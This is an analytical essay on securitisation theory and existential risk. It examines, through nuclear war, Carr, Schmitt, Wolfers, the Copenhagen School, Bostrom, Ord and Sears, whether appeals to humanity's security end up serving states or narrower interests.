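# Whose Security Is at Stake When Existential Risk Is Invoked: Humanity, States or Particular Interests

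## What it means to ask whose security is at stake

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of what its future could have held. The term dates from the early 2000s, and writers on the subject usually mean nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Many of them ask governments to treat the survival of humanity as a matter of security. Critics, mostly from international relations, answer that humanity lacks the government, budget and army that states have. They suspect that a call to protect everyone will end up protecting a state, a group of states, an elite or a firm.

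Both sides use words with technical meanings in security studies, the branch of international relations that deals with threats and protection. Nuclear war is a good example for introducing these words because people have described it as a danger to several different things.

### One war, described three ways

If two nuclear-armed states went to war and cities burned, smoke from the fires could rise into the upper atmosphere, spread around the globe and block sunlight. Scientists warned in the 1980s that a large war might cause a "nuclear winter" in this way. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies report that the US Congress ordered, re-examines the question.

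Even a regional nuclear war might affect people far from the fighting. Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar*, describes a University of Exeter model of a war on the border between Ukraine and Russia that puts five million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The northern hemisphere would cool by about 1 °C on average in the first year, with drops of up to 5 °C in Russia and 4 °C in the United States. The disturbance would last about six years, and about 40 per cent of the long-lived radioactive material would fall in the southern hemisphere.

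The five million tonnes of smoke is an assumption in the models, though, and the amount of smoke is among the things scientists know least about. The National Academies found the most uncertainty at the start of the chain, in the fires and their emissions, and at the end, in the effects on ecosystems and societies, with errors adding up along the way. Scientists remain divided over the climate effects, as Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* Estimates of deaths also vary widely. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a Stanford University announcement of a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, puts possible deaths from the explosions in the hundreds of millions and says that climate change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many, close to everyone alive. Nobody can say with confidence that a nuclear war would end humanity, but the harm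 could plausibly reach far beyond the states that fight, which is enough to raise the question of whom to protect.

To a defence ministry, nuclear war threatens the state: its territory, its government and its power to act. The usual protection is deterrence. The state keeps enough weapons to strike back after an attack and makes sure its rival knows it, counting on the rival not to attack. NATO applies the same approach to a group of states. The state must also protect these weapons, because a rival that could destroy them all in a first strike would not be deterred. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*, notes that Chinese strategists worry about American non-nuclear weapons that could threaten China's nuclear forces.

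Someone who starts from individual people will worry instead about who has a cellar, who has clean water and who eats in the second winter. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *White Paper* on cascading disasters describes how even a limited nuclear exchange could sharply raise food prices and bring down water and power systems far from any blast, just when governments are least able to cope. Shelters help against blast and fallout but don't produce food, so relief planners look at "resilient foods", sources that could make up for a worldwide failure of ordinary farming. The evidence on them is still thin, so *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* calls for pilot field trials under simulated nuclear-winter conditions.

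If the aim is to protect the human species, deterrence looks like part of the problem. It works only while nuclear war remains possible, and even a small yearly chance of failure adds up over enough decades. Lewis-Jones concludes that the security of humanity probably depends on abolishing nuclear weapons; others have proposed putting them under international control. He cites war games about Taiwan, run by two American institutions, in which 3 of 15 rounds ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. War games are weak evidence of how often real leaders would go that far, but these suggest that the players did not always find a way to stop. Defenders of deterrence can reply that any state that hid a few warheads would gain an advantage in a disarmed world, and that abolition might bring back the great-power wars that they believe nuclear weapons have prevented.

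All three descriptions can be true of the same war. They support different policies, because the arsenal that protects one state is part of the danger to humanity, and neither deterrence nor a treaty would provide food if it failed. However, a government can have other reasons for supporting a measure that humanity needs. Vuori, who has studied how China's leaders talk about global dangers, finds that China calls for the abolition of nuclear weapons and criticises deterrence, but he found no Chinese argument for this based on a physical threat to humanity.

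### Security and the thing it protects

*The Meaning of 'Security'*, a book chapter, defines security as "an objective condition of relative safety from harm". The condition must be objective because people can feel safe and be wrong, as most of the Titanic's passengers were. Safety is relative because no protection is complete and all protection requires giving something up. The definition does not specify what deserves protection, and states have passed laws and spent money to protect wetlands, languages and the rule of law as well as borders. Security always means protecting something that somebody values. Scholars call this the referent object, the thing a speaker describes as threatened and deserving protection.

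The right security measure depends on both the referent object and the threat. A company protects its data from thieves with encryption and from floods by keeping a copy somewhere else. Between the wars, European governments equated security with armed defence of the state. The chapter suggests they would have done much better to prevent the rise of Nazism.

For a long time, hardly anyone needed to name the referent object. Security meant a state's capacity to defend itself against outside threats to its survival, according to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025). By the end of the Cold War, scholars were arguing over whether security also covered poverty, migration or the environment. The Copenhagen School, a group around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, emerged from that debate. It shifted attention from the dangers themselves to the people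 who declare them.

### Securitisation, with the Iraq war as an example

Securitisation occurs when someone presents an issue as a threat to the survival of a referent object, and an audience accepts the claim and, with it, measures outside normal politics. The 2003 Iraq war illustrates each of these elements.

1. An actor makes a claim. The governments of George W. Bush in the United States and Tony Blair in Britain said that Saddam Hussein's Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.
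2. The claim puts a referent object in danger. Here it was first of all the speakers' own countries.
3. The actor asks for something that people would not ordinarily accept, in this case the invasion of a country that had not attacked either of them.
4. An audience says yes or no. Until it says yes, the actor has only tried to securitise the issue.

The fourth step is more complicated than it sounds. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a survey of the research, discusses Paul Roe's study of Britain's decision to go to war in Iraq. Blair failed to win over the public, but Parliament, which had the power to authorise the war, voted for it. Moral support and formal permission can thus come from different people. One might add that neither audience included the Iraqis, who had the most to lose.

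Iraq turned out to have no such weapons, and this has fed a dispute about the theory. The Copenhagen School compares securitisation to making a promise or a bet, which people do by saying the words. *The Meaning of ‘Security’* objects that calling Iraq a threat did not make it one, and that a theory that does not separate real from perceived threats cannot explain what went wrong in 2003. Vuori defends a more modest version, in which an audience's agreement changes the status of the issue, and with it what the speaker may do, whether or not the danger is real. I think this leaves two separate things to check in each case, whether the danger is real and who gains power when people accept that it is.

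Calling a warning securitisation also does not show that the speaker is bluffing. Winston Churchill's accurate warnings about Hitler were an attempt at securitisation, though a failed one.

Macrosecuritisation is securitisation whose referent object is larger than a state, such as a civilisation or all humanity. Buzan and Wæver developed the idea in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). Their proposed cases were the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the "war on terror".

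Vuori points to two ways in which appeals to global security differ from appeals to national security. Most legal systems give officials new powers once a government declares a national emergency, while an international declaration of a climate emergency empowers almost nobody. Talk of national security also openly serves a national interest, whereas talk of global security is often presented as if it had no author and served no one in particular.

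### Realism and the national interest

Realists, the scholars of international relations who treat states as the main actors, have long been suspicious of appeals that don't identify who is making them. They start from the premise that no authority stands above states, so a state under attack has no equivalent of the police to rely on. Each state must therefore look after itself, which realists call self-help, and put its own survival first, since it can pursue no other aim without it. States remain suspicious of one another, and force remains the last resort. The national interest is what a government holds to be good for its state, though people within the state may dispute both its content and the government's right to decide it. When a government claims to speak for humanity, a realist will ask what that government stands to gain. Uchaev and Kvartalnov argue in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization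 of Global Threats* that the same structure helps explain why appeals to humanity tend to lose to appeals to the state.

Lewis-Jones recalls that Hans Morgenthau and Reinhold Niebuhr, two of the best-known realists of the twentieth century, came to consider some form of world government the answer to nuclear weapons. They started from survival, as realism does, and reasoned that self-help fails if a state can no longer protect its people from destruction by arming itself.

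### Two meanings of "existential"

In security studies, an existential threat is a threat to the survival of any referent object, meaning whatever is to be secured, which is most often a single state. When China's former president Hu Jintao spoke of "existential security issues" abroad, he meant issues for China. Writers on existential risk decide in advance that the referent object is humanity. For the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, existential risks are risks of human extinction or of the permanent destruction of humanity's potential.

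Either humanity or a state can be secure when the other is not. Poland ceased to exist as a state in 1795, but humanity survived. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might permanently destroy humanity's potential, even though the state that ran it would be perfectly secure.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, note that the line between "risk" and "threat" also blurs. A threat is imminent, and one can trace how it would cause harm, whereas a risk can be distant and uncertain. Treating risks like threats may help people prepare for remote disasters, but it can also extend emergency measures to more and more things that might someday go wrong.

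A text can shift from humanity's security to the state's without its author saying so. Lewis-Jones defines existential security by the survival of humanity, but later, when discussing war between NATO and Russia, he writes that nuclear weapons "ensure existential insecurity, with no guarantee of national survival", which shifts the concern to the nation. This does little damage to his argument, because he argues openly that a nuclear winter would destroy both. But it overlooks wars that would destroy one or two states and leave most of the world hungry but alive.

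The same slide can also lead to a conclusion he would never accept. Someone might argue that nuclear war is an existential risk, that our rival's missiles are an existential threat to us, and that we therefore need more missiles. The first two statements may both be true, but they use "existential" in different senses. More missiles protect one state, and if the rival responds by building more, the risk rises for everyone. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposed a security policy with humankind as its referent object and warned that a national-security approach could make such dangers worse. His term for them, "anthropogenic existential threats", applies the older phrase to humanity, so readers have to check the referent object each time they see "existential threat".

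### Four questions

An introduction to securitisation theory by E-International Relations suggests asking who is to be secured, from what, and by whom. Appeals to humanity also call for some attention to interests and consent. Four questions cover these points, and they apply as well to atomic energy in 1946 as to artificial intelligence now.

1. Who, according to the speaker, is in danger? The answer may change between the opening of a speech and the policy at the end of it.
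2. Who says so? Somebody always does, even when the warning comes in the name of everyone.
3. Who gains and who loses from the proposed measures? A gain for the speaker does not make the danger false. Blair and Bush may have believed every word about Iraq, and a government that profits from an arms treaty may still be right that the arms could kill us all.
4. Who can object? Wæver's preference, in a phrase that Vuori quotes, is for "less security, more politics", because an issue that has become a matter of survival leaves little room for argument. Some people have no room to begin with. In the Exeter model a large share of the fallout lands in the southern hemisphere, where nobody has a vote in Moscow or Washington.

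## The charge that security for society or humanity is security for a state

The suspicion that appeals to everyone's interests benefit someone in particular is older than securitisation theory. Between the late 1920s and the early 1950s, E. H. Carr, Carl Schmitt and Arnold Wolfers each gave it a form that critics still use. Carr and Schmitt directed it at people who claimed to speak for the whole world, and Wolfers at people who claimed to speak for the nation. It is therefore hard to settle whose security is at stake by saying that "humanity" really means the state, since appeals to the nation can also serve narrower interests.

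### Carr on the harmony of interests

Carr was a British historian and former diplomat. His book *The Twenty Years' Crisis* was in page proof when Britain declared war on Germany in 1939, according to The National Interest's *E.H. Carr*. In it, he attacked a belief common among supporters of the League of Nations that the interests of states, properly understood, do not conflict.

The idea came from economics. A baker who cares only about his own profit still feeds the town, so economists could argue that each person's interest and the community's interest go together. Carr objected to extending this to countries. Suppose one country has the most efficient factories in the world. It gains from open markets everywhere, and its economists can sincerely argue that free trade makes the world richer. But in a country trying to build its first steelworks, cheap imports may bankrupt them.

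Carr said much the same about peace. A state that got what it wanted from the last war has good reason to oppose another, while a state that lost territory takes a call for peace as a demand to accept the loss. Times Higher Education's *The Canon* (2009) credits him with explaining why the dissatisfied powers of 1918 saw little harmony between their interests and those of the victors.

In the passages that Domsalla collects from Carr's book, the believer in harmony is unconsciously "clothing his own interest in the guise of a universal interest", and privileged groups invoke the doctrine in perfect sincerity, so Carr was not accusing the League's supporters of lying. This makes the charge hard to escape, because proving that a speaker means well does not answer it. The charge is also hard to prove. If honest and dishonest speakers would use the same words, the evidence has to come from conduct,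 above all from what a government does once its principle works against its interests. Carr needs evidence like Britain's shift from preaching free trade while its industry led the world to introducing general tariffs in 1932, when its industry no longer led.

Carr's argument also applies to realists. If principles reflect the position of the people who state them, the claim that they do must also reflect the position of whoever makes it. In the 1930s, scholars in Germany and Italy were already defending their governments' policies in the name of realism. Carr saw at least part of this difficulty and wrote a chapter on the limits of realism. According to The National Interest, he also thought that a purpose could affect power so long as it was realistic. *EH Carr's The Twenty Years' Crisis*, a later reassessment, describes the book as "counter-hegemonic", meaning an attack on the ideas of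 the dominant powers. Read that way, Carr was objecting to strong states that take their own morality for everyone's. Some principles might still serve everyone, but strong states would have to show that theirs do.

Carr's opponents did not always get the chance to argue the point. Rood (2026) describes a letter in which Alfred Zimmern, an internationalist, encouraged another critic of Carr to write a book in reply. Zimmern did not know that Carr's book would give him a lasting reputation as a utopian, a label that can stop people from asking whether he was right about anything.

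### Schmitt on wars in humanity's name

The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt defined politics by the distinction between friend and enemy in *The Concept of the Political*, first published in 1927. Two groups are enemies, in his sense, if they might really go to war and kill each other. Enemies are still human, so humanity as such has no enemy, at least not on this planet, and therefore cannot wage war.

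Yet states do say that they are fighting for humanity. Schmitt argued that such a state takes a universal concept and uses it against its opponent. Since both sides are human, the state can speak for humanity only by denying that its opponent belongs to it. He expected such wars to be especially cruel, because an outlaw from humanity has no claim to mercy. His example was the old argument that nature had outlawed peoples who ate human flesh, which he connected with the extermination of the Indians of North America. He added drily that a people might one day be outlawed just for failing to pay its debts.

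Schmitt's often quoted line, "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat", is adapted from the French anarchist Proudhon. The blogger ayjay, in *humanism renewed*, points out that people usually omit the next sentence, in which Schmitt warns against confiscating and monopolising the word. On this reading, he is attacking the monopoly and leaves the concept of humanity intact. That seems right, since he could hardly complain of "inhumanity" without that concept.

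According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, Schmitt sided with the Nazis after 1933 and never repented. He defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial and worked to purge German jurisprudence of Jewish influence. He lost his position in 1936 after quarrels with academic rivals, then turned to international law, apparently to justify Nazi expansion.

Schmitt's bad character does not make his argument wrong, but the argument has a gap that suited his politics. He was very suspicious of claims made on behalf of humanity but did not question claims made on behalf of the nation. He held that only the members of a group can judge whether another group threatens their way of life, so no outsider may tell them that they are wrong. He based this on an analogy with a person who acts in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a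 political community can "die" while all its members go on living, and that drawing a line against an enemy partly creates the community it is supposed to defend.

Schmitt's argument also requires an enemy with a will. Soot in the stratosphere has no will, and protecting people from it need not exclude anyone from humanity. The argument can apply when protection means stopping someone. A virus is not an enemy in his sense, but a country that others accuse of releasing it may soon become one.

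### Wolfers on the nation

Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, examined the nation in the same way. He did not oppose national defence, but he worried that "national interest" and "national security" had become so popular that people could attach them to whatever policy they favoured.

He compared two American debates. In the early years of the New Deal, the historian Charles Beard asked whether foreign policy served the nation or only the material interests of powerful groups within it. By 1952, people who appealed to the national interest feared that policymakers were sacrificing the nation to "all of mankind". An appeal once used to criticise selfishness within the country was now used to demand that the country act more selfishly towards the rest of the world. Even for the St Lawrence Seaway, a shipping route with a plainly economic purpose, some supporters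 spoke mainly of its military value, while some opponents said that it would be vulnerable to attack.

Wolfers described security as the protection of values that a nation already has. How modest this aim is depends on the values. Most nations want to protect their independence and territory, but some also protect foreign investments or distant regions in which they claim a special interest. A government may acquire a military base to protect an earlier possession and then need to protect the base as well. Wolfers observed that this process has no logical stopping point short of world domination. Yet survival, which justifies the greatest sacrifices, has rarely been at stake for the major powers.

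More security can also mean higher taxes, fewer social benefits or longer military service, and Wolfers noted that the people who bear most of the burden may not think a little extra safety is worth it. An official who says "the nation needs this" has already decided which values count, how much protection is enough and who will make the sacrifices.

Wolfers thought national independence could be worth almost any sacrifice where no other community offered the same order, justice and liberty, and that a security policy might be admirable or terrible depending on the case. He did not conclude that the phrase was empty, but Buzan and Hansen, in *The Evolution of International Security Studies*, take from him mainly the point that the word has rhetorical force and little meaning of its own. Baldwin argues that clear concepts matter in practice because without them policymakers find it difficult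 to tell one policy from another.

An appeal to a state's security may itself serve an army, an industry or a political party. A critic who finds that an appeal to humanity serves a state therefore has not yet shown whose interests it ultimately serves, and cannot treat national security as the honest alternative.

### Who speaks for a society?

In the 1990s, security scholars tried using society, which lies between the state and humanity, as a referent object. Wæver, Buzan and colleagues set out the idea of societal security in a 1993 book on identity and migration in Europe. They argued that a state that loses its sovereignty does not survive, while a society that loses its identity fears it will no longer be able to live as itself. Such a society is usually a nation or another large community whose members think of themselves as "we".

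European integration gave them a reason to separate the security of society from that of the state. As control of borders and economic policy moved to the European level, a nation that felt threatened could no longer simply call on its own state for help. In his 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver gives the example of Denmark, where there had been a run of television programmes and seminars on "Danishness". He took these as a way for Danes to defend their identity through culture while accepting political integration, and thought this might be better for Europe than asking the state to close the border.

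One problem with the idea was that anyone can claim to speak for a society, whereas a state has a government that can speak for it. Bill McSweeney, a peace researcher at Trinity College Dublin, made this a fundamental objection. He argued that the Copenhagen School treated a society's identity as a fixed thing that outsiders could damage, when people constantly argue about their identity and remake it. People with the power to define the community therefore also define its security. If a Danish party says that mosques threaten Danishness, a scholar who then reports a threat to "Danish identity" has adopted the party's definition and excluded Danish Muslims, who may define it differently, from the society under study.

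Wæver had made this criticism easier by building on the sociologist Émile Durkheim's view that society is a reality in its own right, more than the sum of its members. In their reply, Buzan and Wæver agreed that people construct identities but said that an identity can become settled enough for people to act as if it were fixed. Scholars can study how this happens, and how a group comes to see its identity as threatened, without endorsing anyone's version of that identity.

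Wæver had already conceded a good deal to this charge in his 1995 chapter. He warned against imagining society as undifferentiated and wrote that it "never speaks, it is only there to be spoken for". One can judge only in hindsight how much backing a self-appointed spokesman had. Wæver thought German neo-Nazis sometimes had some, while left-wing terrorists who killed in the people's name had hardly any. He found one case, Civic Forum during the Velvet Revolution in Czechoslovakia, in which a group briefly spoke for society with almost no dispute.

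This reply answers the complaint about fixed identities better than the one about power. A scholar can record which spokesman won without endorsing him, but the record contains little about the people nobody heard. McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, makes this criticism of the theory as a whole. He argues that scholars who concentrate on what dominant actors say, usually political leaders, may help preserve the existing distribution of power. He cites Roxanne Lynn Doty, who showed that people can also discuss immigration in terms of the security of immigrants. A study that looks only for leaders naming threats would probably miss such discussions.

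Claims to speak for humanity's security raise all the difficulties of claims to speak for a society's, and some others. Members of a nation can disown a spokesman through elections, newspapers and sometimes revolution, but humanity has no comparable means.

### The individual as an alternative

One way around the problem is to start from individuals, as the UN Development Programme did in its 1994 *Human Development Report*, which popularised the term human security. The report called for freedom from fear and freedom from want, and covered economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political security. Because the individual can be anyone, human security is also a claim about humanity. It does not require a common identity, since a hungry person counts whatever group she belongs to.

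States soon adopted the phrase "human security." Canada used it mostly to mean protection from violence, and Japan mostly to mean development and relief from poverty. Critics complained that each government had chosen the part that suited its existing foreign policy. They also complained that an idea meant for judging states by how people live had become a flattering name for what states did abroad.

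The charge has some merit, but a government can adopt this language for its own reasons and still do some good. Canada's campaign against landmines helped to produce the 1997 treaty, under which members gave up a weapon that their armies had used. Farmers were spared injury as a result, and it would be odd to count that only as a gain for Canada's national interest. The charge is strongest when a government invokes the security of people elsewhere but accepts no obligation that it can't drop when convenient.

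Buzan and Wæver instead doubted that scholars could understand international security by adding up the security of individuals, because groups behave in ways their members do not individually. Wæver went further and questioned whether "security" could be detached from the state at all.

### Why "security" leads back to the state

Wæver wrote in 1995 that the concept of security refers to the state. He accepted that anyone can be secure in the everyday sense, but he meant that "security" in politics names a particular practice, with a history in which states threatened one another and defended their independence. He found no comparable tradition of thought about security without states. Writers who wanted a wider concept still started from national security, as their repeated use of phrases such as "not only" and "more than" showed.

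He also thought a wider notion of security would soon cover everything. The peace researchers Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg had defined security through four human needs: survival, development, freedom and identity. Almost any misfortune interferes with one of these, so almost any policy could become a security policy.

Wæver's more worrying argument was that the state and its elites decide in the end when an issue justifies measures outside normal politics, so self-serving use of that power is very hard to avoid. Communist governments in Eastern Europe, for example, could treat almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a threat to the system's survival. Western governments that wanted change there had to avoid giving them an excuse to do so.

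This could happen even with a danger as impersonal as pollution. Wæver collected warnings from several scholars about the phrase "environmental security". Richard Moss feared that it would bring in centralised state agencies, which are suited to armed attacks but often handle environmental problems badly. Daniel Deudney feared that it would bring in nationalism, which tends to divide the world into "us" and "them". People who look for a threat from abroad may also overlook the pollution they produce themselves. After 1989, security institutions had lost their main opponent and took up subjects such as the environment partly to stay relevant.

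Wæver did not think that critics could simply replace the elites' false version of security with the people's true one. He considered all attempts to define people's "objective interests" failures. This is a problem for anyone who wants to unmask appeals to security, because unmasking implies that there is a real interest underneath. But Wæver's view seems too strong when applied to survival, because people disagree much less about whether they want to avoid starvation than about what a good national identity would be.

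His claim about the word itself also has a weakness. A tradition that grew up around states need not stay centred on them, and his own chapter contains two counterexamples. He made society a second centre of the concept, and he described how "European security", which used to mean that each European state was reasonably secure, came to mean the security of Europe as a whole. His argument supports only a warning that officials who hear the word "security" will probably, out of habit, use the tools they already have.

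### Why a rival helps

In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver asked why some appeals above the level of the state succeed and others don't. They restated an earlier finding that most securitisation happens at the middle level, between groups such as states and nations, because such groups can easily present each other as threats. It is also difficult, they argued, to find an audience for claims about the security of individuals or of the whole international system.

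A president who warns about tanks across the border can appeal to a public that already thinks of itself as "we", a parliament that can approve funding and an army that can mobilise. The alarmed neighbour then moves its own tanks, which makes the president's warning look justified. Someone who warns humankind about a danger to all of it has no parliament to ask, and the danger does not respond to the warning in a way that seems to confirm it.

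Some larger framings did take hold, most clearly the Cold War. Each side had a creed that it considered valid for all people, and each had the other as an enemy. A government facing a local revolt could describe the rebels as communists, or as agents of imperialism, and ask a superpower for weapons. Buzan and Wæver, borrowing from theorists of hegemony, suggest that a dominant framing has to accommodate and assist many smaller projects. This helps explain the strength of the Cold War framing, since people with quite different quarrels could use it.

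The opponents in the "war on terror" also reinforced each other's claims. George W. Bush used the word "crusade" once, days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and quickly backed away from it. According to Buzan and Wæver, Osama bin Laden then cited it at least five times.

Buzan and Wæver distinguish such framings, which depend on a creed or on the defence of an existing order, from claims about a physical danger to everyone, such as nuclear weapons or climate change. Existential risk belongs mostly with the physical dangers, which lack a convenient opponent. For people who want to protect humanity, the surest way to win an audience may be to name an opponent, but an appeal to humanity that does so looks very much like what Carr and Schmitt described.

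The evidence is limited because there have been only a few framings on this scale. McDonald's criticism also applies to the study of them, since scholars who look for speeches by leaders will mostly find states. States probably do dominate talk of security, but that finding may partly reflect where the scholars looked.

### Four versions of the charge

These writers did not all make the same accusation, and evidence that would support one may be irrelevant to another. This report therefore separates four versions. The classification and the names are its own, though earlier forms of each version appear in the texts above.

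In the disguise version of the charge, "humanity" is a cover for the speaker's own interest, whether or not the speaker knows it. Carr and Schmitt are its main sources. It would be supported if a government invoked humanity only when this was to its advantage, or proposed rules for everybody with an exception for itself. Private records might also show that officials discussed national advantage first and added humanity afterwards. It would be weakened if a government accepted a serious sacrifice or restriction and kept to it when circumstances changed, or if people with opposing interests agreed with the government. Showing that the speaker benefits is not enough, because a policy that is good for everyone is good for the speaker too.

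According to the dependence version of the charge, a plan to protect humanity ends as state security even if the speaker is sincere, because only states have the money, inspectors and armed forces to carry it out. This version owes most to Wæver. Plans that lost their common purpose as governments carried out the parts that served them and dropped the rest would support it. Refuting it would take cases in which states gave up something they considered important to their own security, submitted to outside checks and kept to their commitments. State involvement alone is weak evidence for the charge. Governments did most of the work of eradicating smallpox, and the result protects people everywhere, including those whose governments did nothing.

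The borrowed-methods version of the charge is that protecting humanity brings the enemies, secrecy and emergency powers of national security into politics. Moss and Deudney feared this for the environment, and Hobson and Corry have raised a related worry about existential risk. The charge gains support if secrecy and emergency powers were absent while people treated an issue as ordinary politics and appeared after they started to describe it as a matter of human survival. It loses support if protection proceeds through public science, open inspection and laws that a parliament can repeal. But secrecy can have other causes, since a government would keep the design of a bomb secret whatever it said about humanity.

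The hidden-inequality version holds that talk of one humanity conceals who causes the danger, who bears it and who pays for prevention. McSweeney's objection to "society" is similar, since both concern differences that a collective noun hides. A plan would support this version if it left out the main culprits, or if it made people pay who had contributed little to the danger and had no say. An appeal to humanity that names those responsible and divides the burden accordingly would count against it. So would an appeal from the weaker side, if that side used the word to make its own losses visible. The charge can apply even to a danger that would kill everyone, because people could still disagree about who should pay to prevent it.

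The same case can confirm one version of the charge and refute another. A government might sincerely want to prevent a pandemic, spend heavily on vaccines for foreigners and run the whole programme through its intelligence services. The disguise version would be wrong because the government's aim is sincere, while the borrowed-methods version would be right because intelligence services run the programme. Someone who didn't separate the two versions would have to call the government either a hypocrite or a benefactor.

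### A self-interested warning can be true

None of the four versions of the charge, even if correct, shows that a danger is unreal. A roofer who tells you that your roof is about to collapse stands to make money from repairing it, but whether it collapses depends on the beams. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

Wolfers gives the example of France, which demanded additional guarantees against Germany after the First World War. Other members of the League suspected that the French were being hysterical. At Versailles the British were ready to offer short-term guarantees, but the French insisted that the German danger would become acute only in about ten years. Hitler came to power in 1933. Although France clearly stood to gain from the guarantees, it had more foresight on this point than its allies.

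Carr was good at detecting the interests of satisfied powers behind their talk of peace, and he supported concessions to Germany. The National Interest says of his hopes for appeasement that he "guessed wrong", and adds that everyone who recommends a policy has to guess. His wrong guess does not refute what he said about the satisfied powers, since Britain's love of peace could be self-serving and Hitler could be dangerous at the same time. Finding out how dangerous Hitler was required studying Hitler himself, whatever Britain's motives were.

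Motive still matters in two ways. First, most people cannot check a claim about fallout or a virus themselves, so they have to rely on someone's word, and it is reasonable to rely less on the word of someone who gains by it. That is a reason to look for witnesses with different interests, as a homeowner might ask a second roofer or, better, a surveyor who doesn't sell roofs. Second, motive bears more directly on the remedy than on the danger, since a roofer may be right that the roof is failing and still recommend the most expensive tiles.

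## What existential-risk writers say is threatened

Writers on existential risk all want to protect humanity, but they mean different things by the word and fear different losses. Some would count intelligent machines as our heirs. Some would class a peaceful world that stopped inventing things as a catastrophe, along with extinction. These differences affect how easily a narrower interest can be mistaken for humanity's, because people agree much more readily about not wanting to die than about what their descendants should become.

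### Extinction and lost potential

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. The theft of a car is personal and endurable. Genocide is local but "terminal", meaning it annihilates its victims or cripples them permanently. A thinning ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. They could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

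This definition leaves out many horrors. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as endurable, since humanity could eventually recover, and he didn't consider a nuclear war between India and Pakistan existential either. He noted that such events could be terminal for the people they targeted, and he did not mean that they were acceptable. But he also wrote that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst wars and epidemics so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

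"Earth-originating intelligent life" covers people alive now, future people and any non-human minds that might succeed us. Bostrom named four ways it or its potential could be lost. In a "bang", the only one that necessarily kills anyone, intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", humans survive but never become posthumans, beings with capacities far beyond ours. In a "shriek", posthumans emerge, but their world achieves only a very small part of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value.

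Bostrom was less clear about who decides what counts as a loss. In his account, "terminal" harm depends on the victims' own wishes, because it leaves them unable to live the sort of life they aspire to. But a crunch can happen whatever people want, so a world of contented farmers who never wanted to become posthuman would still have suffered one.

In 2013 he reworded the definition to refer to life's "potential for desirable future development", a version that Hobson and Corry quote. His examples show much of what he meant by "desirable". Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, explain that these examples centre on "technological maturity", the stage at which a civilisation has about as much economic productivity and control over nature as it could ever achieve. On this view, a civilisation suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches that stage or reaches it in a hopelessly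 flawed form.

Ord's shorter definition in *The Precipice* (2020) is that an existential risk threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery or a dystopia with no way out. Ord lets "humanity" include any new kinds of moral agent that humans might create. He postpones much of the judgement about what is desirable. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, his plan is for humanity to reduce existential risk to a negligible level, then spend a period he calls the long reflection, and only afterwards realise its potential. This is more modest than naming the goal in advance, but somebody would still have to govern the world during the reflection and decide which choices to keep open.

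Sears (2020) used a narrower definition, which his abstract limits to dangers that originate in human agency and could cause at least the collapse of civilisation and at most human extinction. This excludes asteroids and futures that are merely disappointing. His referent object is humankind. Anyone applying his definition must decide what counts as civilisation and when it has collapsed, but not which future is desirable.

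Two imaginary futures show how the definitions differ. If people lived in peace for a million years with roughly today's technology, that would be a catastrophe by Bostrom's 2013 definition, debatable by Ord's, and not a catastrophe by Sears's. If humans died out and left behind a flourishing civilisation of machines, that would be a total loss by Sears's definition, but under Bostrom's wording, it is possible that nothing essential would be lost.

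### Sears's alternative to national security

In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, Sears argued that humanity's ability to destroy itself was a material "revolution" that overturned established truths about security and survival. A state that outarms its rivals is still not safe if a war between them could wreck civilisation. Sears also tried to explain why states so often fail to act on such dangers.

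He therefore proposed existential security as a third kind of security policy, alongside national security and human security.

| | National security | Human security | Existential security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referent object | One state | Individual people | Humankind as a whole |
| Threats | Attack or coercion, mainly by other states | Violence, hunger, disease, repression | Human-made dangers that could end civilisation or the species |
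| Means | Armed forces, deterrence, alliances | Development, aid, legal protection | Broad capabilities, mutual restraint, resilience |
| Actors | The state | Governments, UN agencies, charities | States and global political institutions |
| Time span | Present and expected rivalries | Mostly the lives of people now | Many generations |

The columns on national and human security give the usual understanding of those policies. For existential security, the referent object and the threats come from Sears's own abstract, but the means, actors and time span come from an AI-generated abstract on Stafforini's website, which is a weaker source.

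The choice of referent object affects which policies look sensible. Human security concerns individuals, so it gives a strong reason to spend money on malaria, which kills hundreds of thousands of people a year but will never kill everyone. Existential security gives a reason to spend some of that money on preventing a laboratory accident that could threaten humanity's survival but will probably never happen. National security might be a reason to keep a dangerous pathogen in a military laboratory in case a rival has it too, which illustrates Sears's warning about thinking in national terms.

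The means differ as well. A government can buy tanks on its own, but mutual restraint requires its rival's cooperation. If it gives up a weapon and its rival does not, it takes a risk that its citizens may not forgive. Resilience is easier to build, since a country that stores food or improves its hospitals benefits whatever its neighbours do.

As the row for actors shows, Sears changes what governments should protect but still leaves much of the protecting to them and to global institutions that rely on them for money and inspectors. His framework is therefore open to the dependence version of the charge, that even a sincere plan to protect humanity ends up as state security. Sears could reply that states sometimes act for people beyond their borders, but whether they do so when their own weapons are at stake is a historical question.

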